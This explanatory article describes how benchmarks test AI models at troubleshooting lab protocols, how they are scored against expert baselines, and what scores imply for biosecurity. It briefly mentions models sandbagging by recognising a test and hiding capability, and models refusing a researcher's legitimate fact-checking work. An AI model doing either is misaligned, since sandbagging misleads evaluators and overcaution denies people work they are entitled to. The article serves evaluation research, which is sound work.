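# How biology protocol troubleshooting tests work and what they show about falling AI error

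## Laboratory protocols, their errors, and why AI is tested on them

A protocol is a set of written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure: what to mix, how much, at what temperature, for how long and in what order. Biologists use protocols in the wet lab, where they handle living material and liquids rather than work on a computer. Experiments there often fail, and a good part of a biologist's skill lies in troubleshooting, which means working out from a failed or odd result what went wrong and what to change.

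Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI models, mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can troubleshoot too. A tester gives the model a protocol containing a mistake, or an account of a failed experiment, and scores the answer. A fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and it lets testers compare models on the same tasks.

People test AI on laboratory protocols partly because they want it to be useful to biologists. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because OpenAI reasoned that AI can help biologists only if it reliably interprets failed experiments and ambiguous images. But many of the tests come from people who worry about biological weapons, and AI companies use the scores when deciding how to release a model and what to block.

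### How a protocol goes wrong

Many biology students learn early to purify a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The student puts a few bacteria into broth and leaves the tube shaking overnight at 37 °C. The next morning she collects the cells in a centrifuge, breaks them open with one solution, neutralises the mixture with another, and passes the liquid through a small column containing a silica membrane. DNA sticks to silica in very salty liquid, and it stays on the membrane while a wash containing ethanol removes the salt and leftover protein. A few drops of a low-salt solution then release the DNA into a clean tube.

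If the protocol gives 47 °C instead of 37, the bacteria barely grow. Many kits supply the wash as a concentrate, and the user has to add ethanol before first use. If the protocol omits that step, the wash dissolves the DNA and carries it into the waste. If the last step says 500 microlitres instead of 50, the DNA ends up ten times too dilute. Neither the missing ethanol nor the wrong volume is noticeable at the time. The student finds out when she measures the tube at the end of the second day, or perhaps on the fourth, when a sequencing company reports that it couldn't read the DNA. She then has to start again from fresh bacteria, and if the error is in the protocol rather than her technique, she will repeat it.

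An empty tube also has more than one possible cause. The ethanol may have been missing from the wash, the cells may never have broken open, or the bacteria may have been grown without the antibiotic, in which case they tend to lose the plasmid. If the student kept the waste liquid, she can narrow this down by checking it for DNA. DNA in the waste suggests a problem with the wash, while no DNA anywhere suggests an earlier problem. Most troubleshooting involves listing the possible causes, looking for an observation that would distinguish between them, and changing one thing.

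### Three questions about "fixing" errors

The claim that AI can now fix protocol errors conflates three separate abilities: answering a test question about an error, repairing a faulty protocol without damaging the sound parts, and giving users error-free advice.

Suppose the student's protocol lacks the line about ethanol. A test maker could turn this into a question by listing the steps, stating that the culture grew well but the final tube held no DNA, and asking what happened. A model that answers "nobody added ethanol to the wash" rightly gets the mark, but it had a lot of help. The wording shows that there is a mistake, and the test maker has already picked out the symptoms that matter.

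Suppose the tester now gives the model the whole protocol and asks for a corrected version. The model adds the ethanol line but also changes the final volume from 50 microlitres to 500, so the procedure still fails. A scorer who checked only for the ethanol would mark the corrected protocol as right.

When a user asks for help, there may be no faulty text to inspect. The model writes the instructions, and a mistake in them is an advice error. Say the student wants more plasmid and asks how to adapt the procedure to 20 millilitres of culture instead of 2. A model that passed the test question by spotting the missing ethanol might still scale up the broth but leave the solutions for breaking and neutralising the cells at their old volumes. Many of the cells then stay intact, and the column may clog. The student can't tell from the wording that the answer is wrong, because it reads as fluently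 as the correct answer about ethanol.

A model is also more likely to make an error in a longer protocol. A test question needs one right answer, while a protocol might contain 30 quantities, times and temperatures. If a model got each of them right 98% of the time, independently, all 30 would be right in only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of its protocols. These figures are invented, and in practice many errors do no harm. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, points out that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. Still, a model that is very accurate on each item can produce many flawed protocols.

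Testers give the same questions to qualified people so that they can compare a model's score with theirs. The people's score, under stated conditions, is the expert baseline. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives baselines of 48% for a set of chemistry questions and 38% for a set on biology. These experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, which could mean four or more years in biosecurity policy. A model described as "above expert level" can therefore get half the questions wrong, and some of the experts it is compared with may not work at a bench. UK AISI also found the best models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support for wet-lab experiments. This figure is relative to the experts' performance, so it doesn't show how often the models' help was right.

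### Model error as an accidental barrier

Troubleshooting skill is dual-use, because someone growing a virus for vaccine research and someone growing it as a weapon run into much the same failures. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the line between the two uses is hard to draw. Restrictions like this also hinder legitimate users. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check his own review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried ended up refusing, and he went back to checking by hand.

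Like deliberate blocking, a model's errors get in the way of untrained people, though nobody planned them. Someone with no training who follows wrong advice ends up with a failed experiment and no idea why. Anthropic described such errors in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that a company publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, its safeguards and the decisions about its release. It judged that the model could not stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon, partly because the model tended to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Reviewers found scaling errors of roughly a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

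So this barrier is highest for people with the least training, and experts can overcome much of it. It is also unlikely to last, because developers want fewer errors for reasons unrelated to weapons, and each improvement that helps a cancer laboratory also lowers the barrier for everyone else. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the chat transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes recorded there.

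How much this matters depends on what else stands in a beginner's way. The obstacle usually cited is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an experienced practitioner. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, even flawless text from a model would not help a novice much.

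Jia and colleagues reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner learns pipetting or plating bacteria in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to recognise familiar failures, such as contamination or a low yield, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no documentation covers takes years. They add that a dangerous outcome may not require some of the judgement that is hardest to acquire. These distinctions help in interpreting benchmarks, because "troubleshooting" can mean either recognising familiar failures or diagnosing undocumented ones, and a test score means little unless the reader knows which skill the questions require.

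In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do such work without the usual hands-on training. It is weak evidence about biology, though, because it concerns chemistry and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

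AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) makes the most alarming version of the argument. The commentary, written after several models outscored most of the expert virologists they were compared with on the Virology Capabilities Test, contrasts a few hundred people from top virology programmes with hundreds of millions of chatbot users. It argues that if those users gain the same skills, the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. This assumes that access to a chatbot gives users the skills, which depends largely on whether they can rely on its advice. A user who cannot catch the model's errors has less help than a virologist would provide. Even so, the argument seems right that chatbots increase the risk. A Belfer Center analysis likewise identifies lower skill barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate misuse risk.

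### What a test score can rule out

These tests are most useful to developers when models do badly. The argument assumes that a model must be able to explain why experiments fail in order to coach a beginner through a dangerous procedure. If it cannot do so on paper, it presumably cannot do so for a struggling user either, and the developer has grounds for ruling that danger out. A model that does well on the test may still be unable to coach a beginner, because that takes more than troubleshooting on paper.

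SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends this use of benchmarks, but says a low score counts only if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, with suitable prompts and tools such as web search. If a model scores low because it refuses to answer, or because it recognises the test and hides what it can do, the score is no evidence of safety. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 results from an earlier version with the safeguards against harmful answers removed, though even that version occasionally refused. SecureBio also stresses that wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

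High scores are harder to interpret. The answers may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have learned patterns common to tests. Even if a score reflects real troubleshooting ability, the main obstacles to laboratory work may be obtaining materials or developing manual skill.

Evaluators want to know uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Measuring this requires an experiment with people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a common protocol, some using only the internet and others also using OpenAI's o1 model. SecureBio estimates that a well-powered trial costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for building a benchmark. Such trials are also slow, and newer models may be out within months of the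 result.

Uplift is also the difference in results between a group with AI and a group without it. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a hypothetical test in which participants get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months. If both groups did well, that would be bad news about biology, but the AI would not be the cause, and safeguards on models would probably do little about it.

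The leading models now do well on many of these tests, so developers have had to decide how to act without the reassurance of a low score. They mostly act as if the models were dangerous without asserting that they are. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is "treating" its three new models as High capability in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored well above the expert average on virology questions, and concluded only that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Shanghai AI Lab included protocol troubleshooting in its tests of 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning zone for biological and chemical risks, and added that any stronger claim would need detailed study of how an attack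 might unfold.

This is about as much as a high score supports, though it can look like evasion. For help with known weapons, the case for safety now depends on safeguards such as filters and access controls. For new weapons, Anthropic's case still depends partly on the model making mistakes, so it weakens if the model stops making them.

Developers can also compare a new model with an older one instead of judging its risk in absolute terms. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already evaluated, the developer can draw an inference about its relative risk. This comparison takes little work, but it is only as sound as the verdict on the older model. AI Frontiers complains of a separate problem, that companies set their thresholds for concern so high that a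 real virologist, who scores below today's best models, would not reach them.

Outsiders could check such reasoning more easily if developers said in advance which result would change their minds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed the reports on recent models against a reporting framework called STREAM and found that none concretely specified such a result, included an example question, or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance.

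## Tests that introduce an error into a published protocol

The simplest way to test troubleshooting is to put an error into a protocol that works, as in the plasmid question about the missing ethanol. This is an introduced error, as opposed to a natural error, which somebody made while writing or running a real protocol. Introduced errors are easy to produce, and the marker knows the right answer in advance because the test maker chose the error.

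Three benchmarks introduce an error into a published protocol. ProtocolQA is the laboratory protocol section of *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 biology questions announced by the research organisation FutureHouse (Rodriques, 2024). Igor Ivanov published BioLP-bench the same year. ProtocolQA2 has 125 tasks and is part of LABBench2, which several of the LAB-Bench researchers released in 2026 at the company Edison Scientific.

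### From a working protocol to a test question

Suppose a test maker starts with a protocol for PCR, a routine method for copying a stretch of DNA. A machine repeatedly takes the sample through three temperatures. At about 95 °C the two strands of the DNA separate, at about 58 °C short starter pieces called primers attach to them, and at 72 °C an enzyme builds the new strands. The test maker changes 95 to 75. Most DNA stays double-stranded at 75 °C, so the primers cannot attach and the enzyme copies nothing. The test maker then writes a short scene in which a biologist runs the product on a gel and sees no band where the copied DNA should be. The model has to identify what went wrong, and the correct answer is that the first temperature was too low.

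Many changes to a protocol would make a bad test question. Raising the 58 °C step to 60 °C might weaken the result in one laboratory and do nothing in another, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for ignoring it. For ProtocolQA2, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (*LABBench2*, 2026) told their contracted biologists to introduce an error, such as a different incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous negative result, and then to write a question around that result. The original ProtocolQA sometimes removed a detail instead of altering one, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

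Because the introduced error must cause a clear failure, these tests tend to use large mistakes. OpenAI, which adapted ProtocolQA for its own use, describes the test's errors as "egregious" and its protocols as common. Most of the questions therefore probably test whether a model can spot familiar failures rather than diagnose undocumented ones.

ProtocolQA2 uses longer and more complicated protocols. Some come from protocols.io, a website where scientists post their methods, and some from STAR Methods, the format the publisher Cell Press uses for methods. The biologists could also submit their own protocols, a few of which were unpublished. In some tasks the model receives the document as a PDF and has to find the error, which is closer to what a scientist would do with a downloaded protocol.

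BioLP-bench adds harmless changes to the protocol as decoys. The model being tested must ignore these and find the mistake that would make the experiment fail, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model. In the PCR protocol, a harmless change might be a final hold of seven minutes instead of five. A model that flags whatever looks unusual will often pick this change, so the test requires some judgement about which details matter. It covers 11 techniques, including PCR, DNA sequencing and getting foreign DNA into cells. The model answers in free text, and a second model marks the answer. The report's margins of error imply between 750 and 800 marked answers per model, though some of these could be repeat attempts at the same item.

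A model answering in free text can list many possible causes, and a list of ten from a thirty-step protocol will quite often include the right one. Laurent and colleagues end each ProtocolQA2 prompt by asking for only one important error, since models tend to suggest several changes. This makes marking fairer but makes the test less like lab work, where a short list of causes in order of likelihood is usually the best answer anyone can give.

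None of these tests measures how often a model would wrongly find fault with a sound protocol, because the wording always reveals that something is wrong.

### What the answer options give away

ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test. Rodriques explains that FutureHouse chose this format because it did not think models were reliable enough in 2024 to mark free-text answers. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by checking whether it matches the correct option.

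When ProtocolQA launched in July 2024, the available models did much worse than people, but OpenAI's o1-preview caught up two months later. The first version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, reports that the older GPT-4o scored 57.4% on the 108 public questions, near-final versions of o1-preview scored 73% to 75%, and the final version scored 81%. OpenAI gave no human score alongside these results, but the LessWrong post cited one from the makers of the benchmark, whose experts had scored about 79% using Google. Shanghai AI Lab gives the same baseline.

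The two-point lead is about two questions out of 108, and a score near 80% on a test that short has a margin of error of plus or minus seven or eight points. OpenAI's chart also scored each model on its most common answer in 32 attempts, which usually raises the score a little. So o1-preview was about level with the experts. Even that was awkward for OpenAI, which had used ProtocolQA as an early indicator of wet-lab ability while concluding that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. As the post points out, ProtocolQA could have supported that conclusion only if the model had clearly failed it.

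How much of the 81% was luck? Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *x* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With *k* options it gets 1/*k* of its guesses right, so its score is *p* = *x* + (1 − *x*)/*k*. Solving for *x* gives the standard correction for guessing:

*x* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

The post lists random guessing on ProtocolQA at 20%, which means each question has five options. Correcting for guessing lowers o1-preview's score from 81% to about 76%, calculated as (0.81 − 0.20)/0.80. The same correction lowers GPT-4o's score from 57% to 47% and the experts' score from 79% to 74%.

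Correcting for guessing matters for judging how much a single model knows, but not for measuring the proportional fall in error between two models on the same multiple-choice test. With five options, the correction multiplies every error rate by 1.25, so o1-preview's error goes from 19% to 24% and GPT-4o's from 43% to 53%. Either way, o1-preview makes a little under half as many errors as GPT-4o.

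In practice, though, models rarely guess at random from all five options. Rodriques warns that they can score above chance by ruling out unlikely options and guessing among the rest. If GPT-4o could always rule out three of the five, *k* would in effect be 2, and its score of 57.4% would mean it knew only 15% of the answers. Nobody can tell from the score alone which value of *k* to use.

LAB-Bench also lets a model decline to answer, so a reader has to check which score a source reports. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, reports accuracy, precision and coverage. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and coverage is the share of questions attempted. A model that attempts 54 of the 108 questions and gets 43 right has a precision of 80% and an accuracy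 of 40%.

### The same questions without options

OpenAI then rewrote the 108 public questions without answer options. The model reads about the protocol and the failed result, then has to write a short answer explaining how to fix the procedure. OpenAI also recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience to answer the questions. In the December version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 57%. Every model scored below both. o1-preview and the full o1 model scored about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

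So o1-preview fell from 81% to under 42%, a drop of at least 39 points, on essentially the same questions. Blind guessing explains about five of those points, and the rest is harder to account for. If its true ability was the share of questions it could answer unaided, at most 42%, it must have chosen correctly on about two thirds of the remaining questions to reach 81%. Blind guessing would have gotten one fifth of them right.

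The most likely explanation is that recognising a remedy is much easier than thinking of it. A model that reads "raise the first step to 95 °C" in a list of options can tell which number might need changing. Options help people too. The experts' score also dropped, from 79% to 57% or 42% depending on the measure, although these were different people and OpenAI may have set them different conditions. Marking probably accounts for part of the drop, because a free-text answer can name a sensible cause that isn't the one in the key. OpenAI does not say who or what marked the answers.

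In late 2024, o1-preview appeared to troubleshoot about as well as an expert on the multiple-choice test, but worse than the median expert when the format changed to open-ended questions. The open-ended result is the better guide to how well a model can help in a laboratory, because a real failed experiment doesn't come with a list of five possible explanations that includes the correct one.

OpenAI kept using the open-ended version. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same 108 questions and 19 experts. The companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), uses a third baseline, the 80th-percentile expert's score of 54%. A model that scored 50% would therefore beat the typical expert (42%) but score below the strongest experts and the group's consensus (57%). When a developer reports that a model is above or below "the expert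 baseline" on this test, that baseline could be 42%, 54% or 57%.

### ProtocolQA2

By 2026, some parts of LAB-Bench were saturated, meaning the top scores were too high to distinguish one model from another. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) introduced a successor that was intended, among other goals, to be harder and that dropped multiple-choice questions entirely.

Scores were 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. That range covers all the types of task that the two benchmarks share, including database searches and work with DNA sequences, not just protocol questions. It also doesn't isolate the effect of removing answer options, because Laurent and colleagues changed several things at once. They attribute the drop partly to free-text answers and partly to more realistic settings, in which a model may have to open a file or find a source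 for itself. OpenAI's rewrite of ProtocolQA is better evidence about the effect of answer format, because it kept the underlying questions.

Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard gives scores for protocols alone. Among the runs it lists for January to March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 61.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 58.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 41.6%. All three had tools, mainly web search and code execution. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 36%.

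Even the top model missed 48 of the 125 errors, a score of 61.6%, more than a year after o1-preview had reached 81% on the original test. The new questions are harder, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, and the lower one doesn't show that models got worse at troubleshooting. The 61.6% can't be compared with a human score either, because Laurent and colleagues report results only for models. Agents have since done better. *Operon-S1* (2026), which describes a controller for biomedical agents, reports 82% on what appears to be about half of ProtocolQA2.

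A free-text test needs a judge, and a different judge might give different marks. One repeat of the test with a different judge produced a similar score. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* reran GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and got 44.7%, against 41.6% originally. The difference is three correct answers, well within the margin of error. The judge declined to mark two of the 125 answers, and Inspect Evals left those out instead of counting them as wrong.

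The set-up may affect scores more than the judge does. Edison Scientific lists two runs of Claude Opus 4.5 without tools, one at 32.8% and the other, labelled a retry, at 48.4%. With tools, the same model scored 51.2% in one run and 31.4% in another. Gaps of 16 and 20 points are larger than chance would normally produce on 125 questions. One of the runs without tools used 3.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the other about 540,000, so perhaps the files reached the model in different forms. Whatever the cause, a ten-point difference between two models on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one is better at finding errors.

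### Why ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench disagreed

BioLP-bench seemed at first to confirm the multiple-choice result. Experts and o1-preview again scored within a few points of each other, though both scored much lower than on ProtocolQA. The published expert baseline is 38.4%, and OpenAI's December system card gives 36% for o1-preview and 33% to 34% for the o1 models.

Commenting on the LessWrong post, Ivanov complained that the two benchmarks give highly inconsistent results, even though they are supposed to evaluate similar things. His example was a pair of 2024 models with similar scores on ProtocolQA, one of which got twice as many answers right as the other on his own test. He thought the tests might not measure what people think they measure, and said that no one knew the cause of the inconsistency. The table includes both models' scores, along with those of o1-preview and the human baselines.

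| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| People | 79% | 38.4% |

A commenter replied in the same discussion that people and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench (the last two rows), so the BioLP-bench questions may simply be twice as hard. The commenter would have found the results more inconsistent if o1-preview had matched people on one test but not the other.

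Greater difficulty explains the lower scores well enough, but not the first two rows. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o's odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about 1.2 times those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a harder test lowered every model's odds by the same factor, that ratio would stay the same and GPT-4o would have scored about 8.5% on BioLP-bench, but it scored 17%.

Part of the mismatch may still be luck. A five-point gap on ProtocolQA is only five or six questions, and a rerun might have shown no gap or one twice as large. Ivanov presumably picked this pair of models because the mismatch was striking. One pair isn't enough to show that two benchmarks measure different abilities.

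The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview gives his complaint more support, because it includes a third test. o1-preview led by about 24 points on multiple-choice ProtocolQA and about 16 on BioLP-bench, but by only 8 on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, even though its questions came from the same 108 items as the multiple-choice ones. o1-preview may have been unusually good at using answer options, for instance by checking each one against the protocol. A user with a failed experiment and no list of options wouldn't benefit from that skill. The open-ended result is also close to the case that the replier said would be inconsistent, because o1-preview matched people on multiple choice but fell short of them on the open-ended questions.

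Ivanov couldn't afford to hire PhD-level scientists like those behind the LAB-Bench baseline, so he used graduate students for his human baseline, and he was unsure that the two groups were comparable. More experienced people might well have scored above 38%, and o1-preview would then have fallen clearly short. The replier also questioned how much time each group had. Because o1-preview nearly tied with graduate students, under conditions that may not match those of ProtocolQA, the BioLP-bench result adds little to the case that models had reached expert level in 2024.

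A human score as low as 38% could also mean that some of the items are faulty. The LessWrong post notes that well-known benchmarks contain many doubtful questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of those in the virology part of the general-knowledge test MMLU were free of errors. Introducing an error deliberately reduces this risk somewhat, because the test maker knows which step changed. But the answer key to a BioLP-bench item also depends on a judgement that the other changes are harmless, and an expert who disagrees about one of them is marked wrong.

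### When the original is online

The easiest working protocols to find are public, so a model's training data may include the unaltered version, or the model may look it up if it has web search. It can then identify the altered step by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the step matters. A scientist with Google could do the same, but this would not show that either could diagnose a failure in a procedure that nobody had written up.

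FutureHouse kept back 20% of the LAB-Bench questions so that it could detect models that had trained on the public ones, but this doesn't help when the source protocol is itself public. Using unpublished protocols does help, but only some of those in ProtocolQA2 are unpublished. Tools including web search added 5 to 8 points to the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but the totals don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning about the experiment and how much from finding the original protocol.

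Test makers can avoid this in two ways. One is to collect natural errors, as the software company Benchling did for BenchBench-Protocol. *K-Bench* (2026) describes that test's items as recovered from real edits that scientists made to published protocols. The other is to start from procedures that are not online, as OpenAI did for TroubleshootingBench, where experts wrote questions about protocols they had carried out themselves.

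## Tests of unpublished expert know-how

The tests used material that is not online, partly to stop models from looking up the original protocol and partly to test tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in lab meetings and from whoever works at the next bench. Models were already good at academic biology, but it was unclear whether they could supply this kind of practical help. In the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow quotes Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who says such help includes interpreting images and knowing things that people learn only from more experienced colleagues.

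SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 to measure unpublished expert know-how. The claim that AI models outscore most expert virologists comes from this test. Four months later, OpenAI launched TroubleshootingBench, another test of practical know-how. No model OpenAI tried reached the expert score the company had set as a threshold.

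### How virologists wrote the questions

Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. (The AI Frontiers commentary puts the number of experts at 57.) SecureBio required at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

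A typical question describes the virus someone has been growing, the cells and conditions used, how long it has been growing, and what has gone wrong. The test-taker must identify the most likely problem or the best next step. The questions cover methods that could be misused and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous to include.

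The web-search filter shows only that a non-expert couldn't find the answers, perhaps because the information was scattered or the non-expert didn't know what to search for. The answers may still have been published. SecureBio itself thinks that models pieced together much of this know-how from papers, online forums and patents.

The test exists in several formats. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response question, in which the model or person sees several statements and must choose all the true ones and no false ones. Here is an invented example about the student's plasmid. Her final tube is empty, but she finds the plasmid in the liquid that ran through the column during the wash. Which of these statements are true?

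1. The wash may have lacked ethanol.
2. The cells never broke open.
3. The bacteria had lost the plasmid.
4. She should check whether anyone added ethanol to the wash concentrate.
5. Growing the bacteria for longer would solve the problem.
6. Using more liquid in the last step would recover the missing DNA.

Statements 1 and 4 are true. Someone who chooses only the first has diagnosed the failure correctly and still gets no marks.

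### What it means to beat 94% of experts

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each expert answered only part of it, so the two scores don't cover the same set of questions.

The 94% comes from a more careful comparison. Each expert named the areas they knew best and received questions on those areas, none of which they had written or reviewed. SecureBio compared each expert's score with o3's score on the same questions, and o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts. For example, a virologist who answered six of 25 questions correctly, or 24%, would rank below o3 if it answered 11 of the same 25 correctly. AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, a difference too small to matter.

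Older models also did well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked in the 81st percentile, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked in the 75th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test, was the first model to beat the median expert. So models could already beat the median expert before the release of "reasoning" models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

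The 94% is the share of experts o3 outscored, not its accuracy, since it failed 56% of the questions. The percentile also doesn't reflect the margin, so beating an expert by one question counts as much as beating her by ten.

Some of the wins and losses will be luck, especially where an expert answered few questions. On a set of ten questions, an expert who normally gets 22% right would score 40% or more about one time in six. Sets can be even shorter. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 on a different biology test in 2026, the only expert to beat the model had answered just two questions in their field.

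The 94% applies only to the people SecureBio recruited, many of them through a conference, and not to virologists in general. It is based on their performance on written questions and doesn't measure who would get an experiment to work.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A formula in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, makes the scoring rule exact:

accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*Ŝ* = *S*]

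Here *N* is the number of questions, *S* is the set of true statements in a question, and *Ŝ* is the set the model chose. The bracket is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all questions.

This rule nearly eliminates the credit for guessing that inflates ProtocolQA scores. Someone who flips a coin for each of six statements will get all six right about 1.6% of the time. But the rule also makes scores much lower than the share of individual statements judged correctly.

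Suppose, for illustration, that every question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently with accuracy *p*. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *p*⁶. An accuracy of 78% per statement gives 0.78⁶, or about 22% of questions, which is close to the experts' score. An accuracy of 87% gives about 43%, which is close to o3's score. On these assumptions, o3 doubled the experts' score by judging nine more statements in every hundred correctly.

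The real number of statements varies. Reflection AI gives a range of four to ten for the 2026 revision of the VCT, so six is realistic but not exact. Working backwards from the published scores gives the following error rates for different numbers of statements:

| Statements per question | Experts' error per statement | o3's error per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 19% |
| 6 | 22% | 13% |
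| 10 | 14% | 8% |

Whichever row is closest to the truth, o3 makes a little over 40% fewer errors per statement than the experts. It fails 28% fewer whole questions (56.2% against 77.9%) and scores about twice as high. All three comparisons describe the same result, but "twice as good as experts" is the most likely to mislead.

The assumption of independence is certainly wrong to some degree. Someone who misdiagnoses the student's failure as a problem with breaking the cells open will probably choose several false statements. When errors cluster like this, more questions have no errors, so a score of 22% would correspond to an accuracy below 78% per statement. The table therefore probably overstates the accuracy of both the experts and o3.

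### Were the experts a fair comparison?

SecureBio's announcement doesn't say how long the experts had or whether they were paid for good answers. Both matter more than usual because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small lapses in care. In the six-statement illustration, if an expert judged 87% of statements correctly when fresh and 78% when tired, her score would fall by half, a drop as large as the gap between o3 and the average expert.

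In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI developers to describe how they recruited human baseline participants, how they elicited the participants' performance, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. Donoughe and another SecureBio researcher co-wrote the standard, so the VCT's makers evidently accept that these details affect how a baseline should be interpreted.

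The matched question sets address much of the complaint that no virologist can know all of virology, but they still depend on experts to judge their own strengths. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his July 2026 farewell as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe reports that scientists generally overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree with one another. He offers this as a reason to take the models' lead seriously, but it also weakens the baseline, because experts who overestimate themselves will claim specialties in which they are only fairly good. A virologist with 20 years' practice in one technique might do much better on questions about it than someone who merely listed it.

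The experts also worked alone, whereas virologists in a laboratory ask each other for help. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls showing pictures of cells and pages of a lab notebook to several colleagues with two to twenty years' experience of a technique. A group might have scored far above 22%. Open Philanthropy's grant page *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000, awarded the month before the test came out, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the VCT.

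OpenAI has a private multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. As with the open-ended ProtocolQA, whether the models outperform experts depends on which baseline is used.

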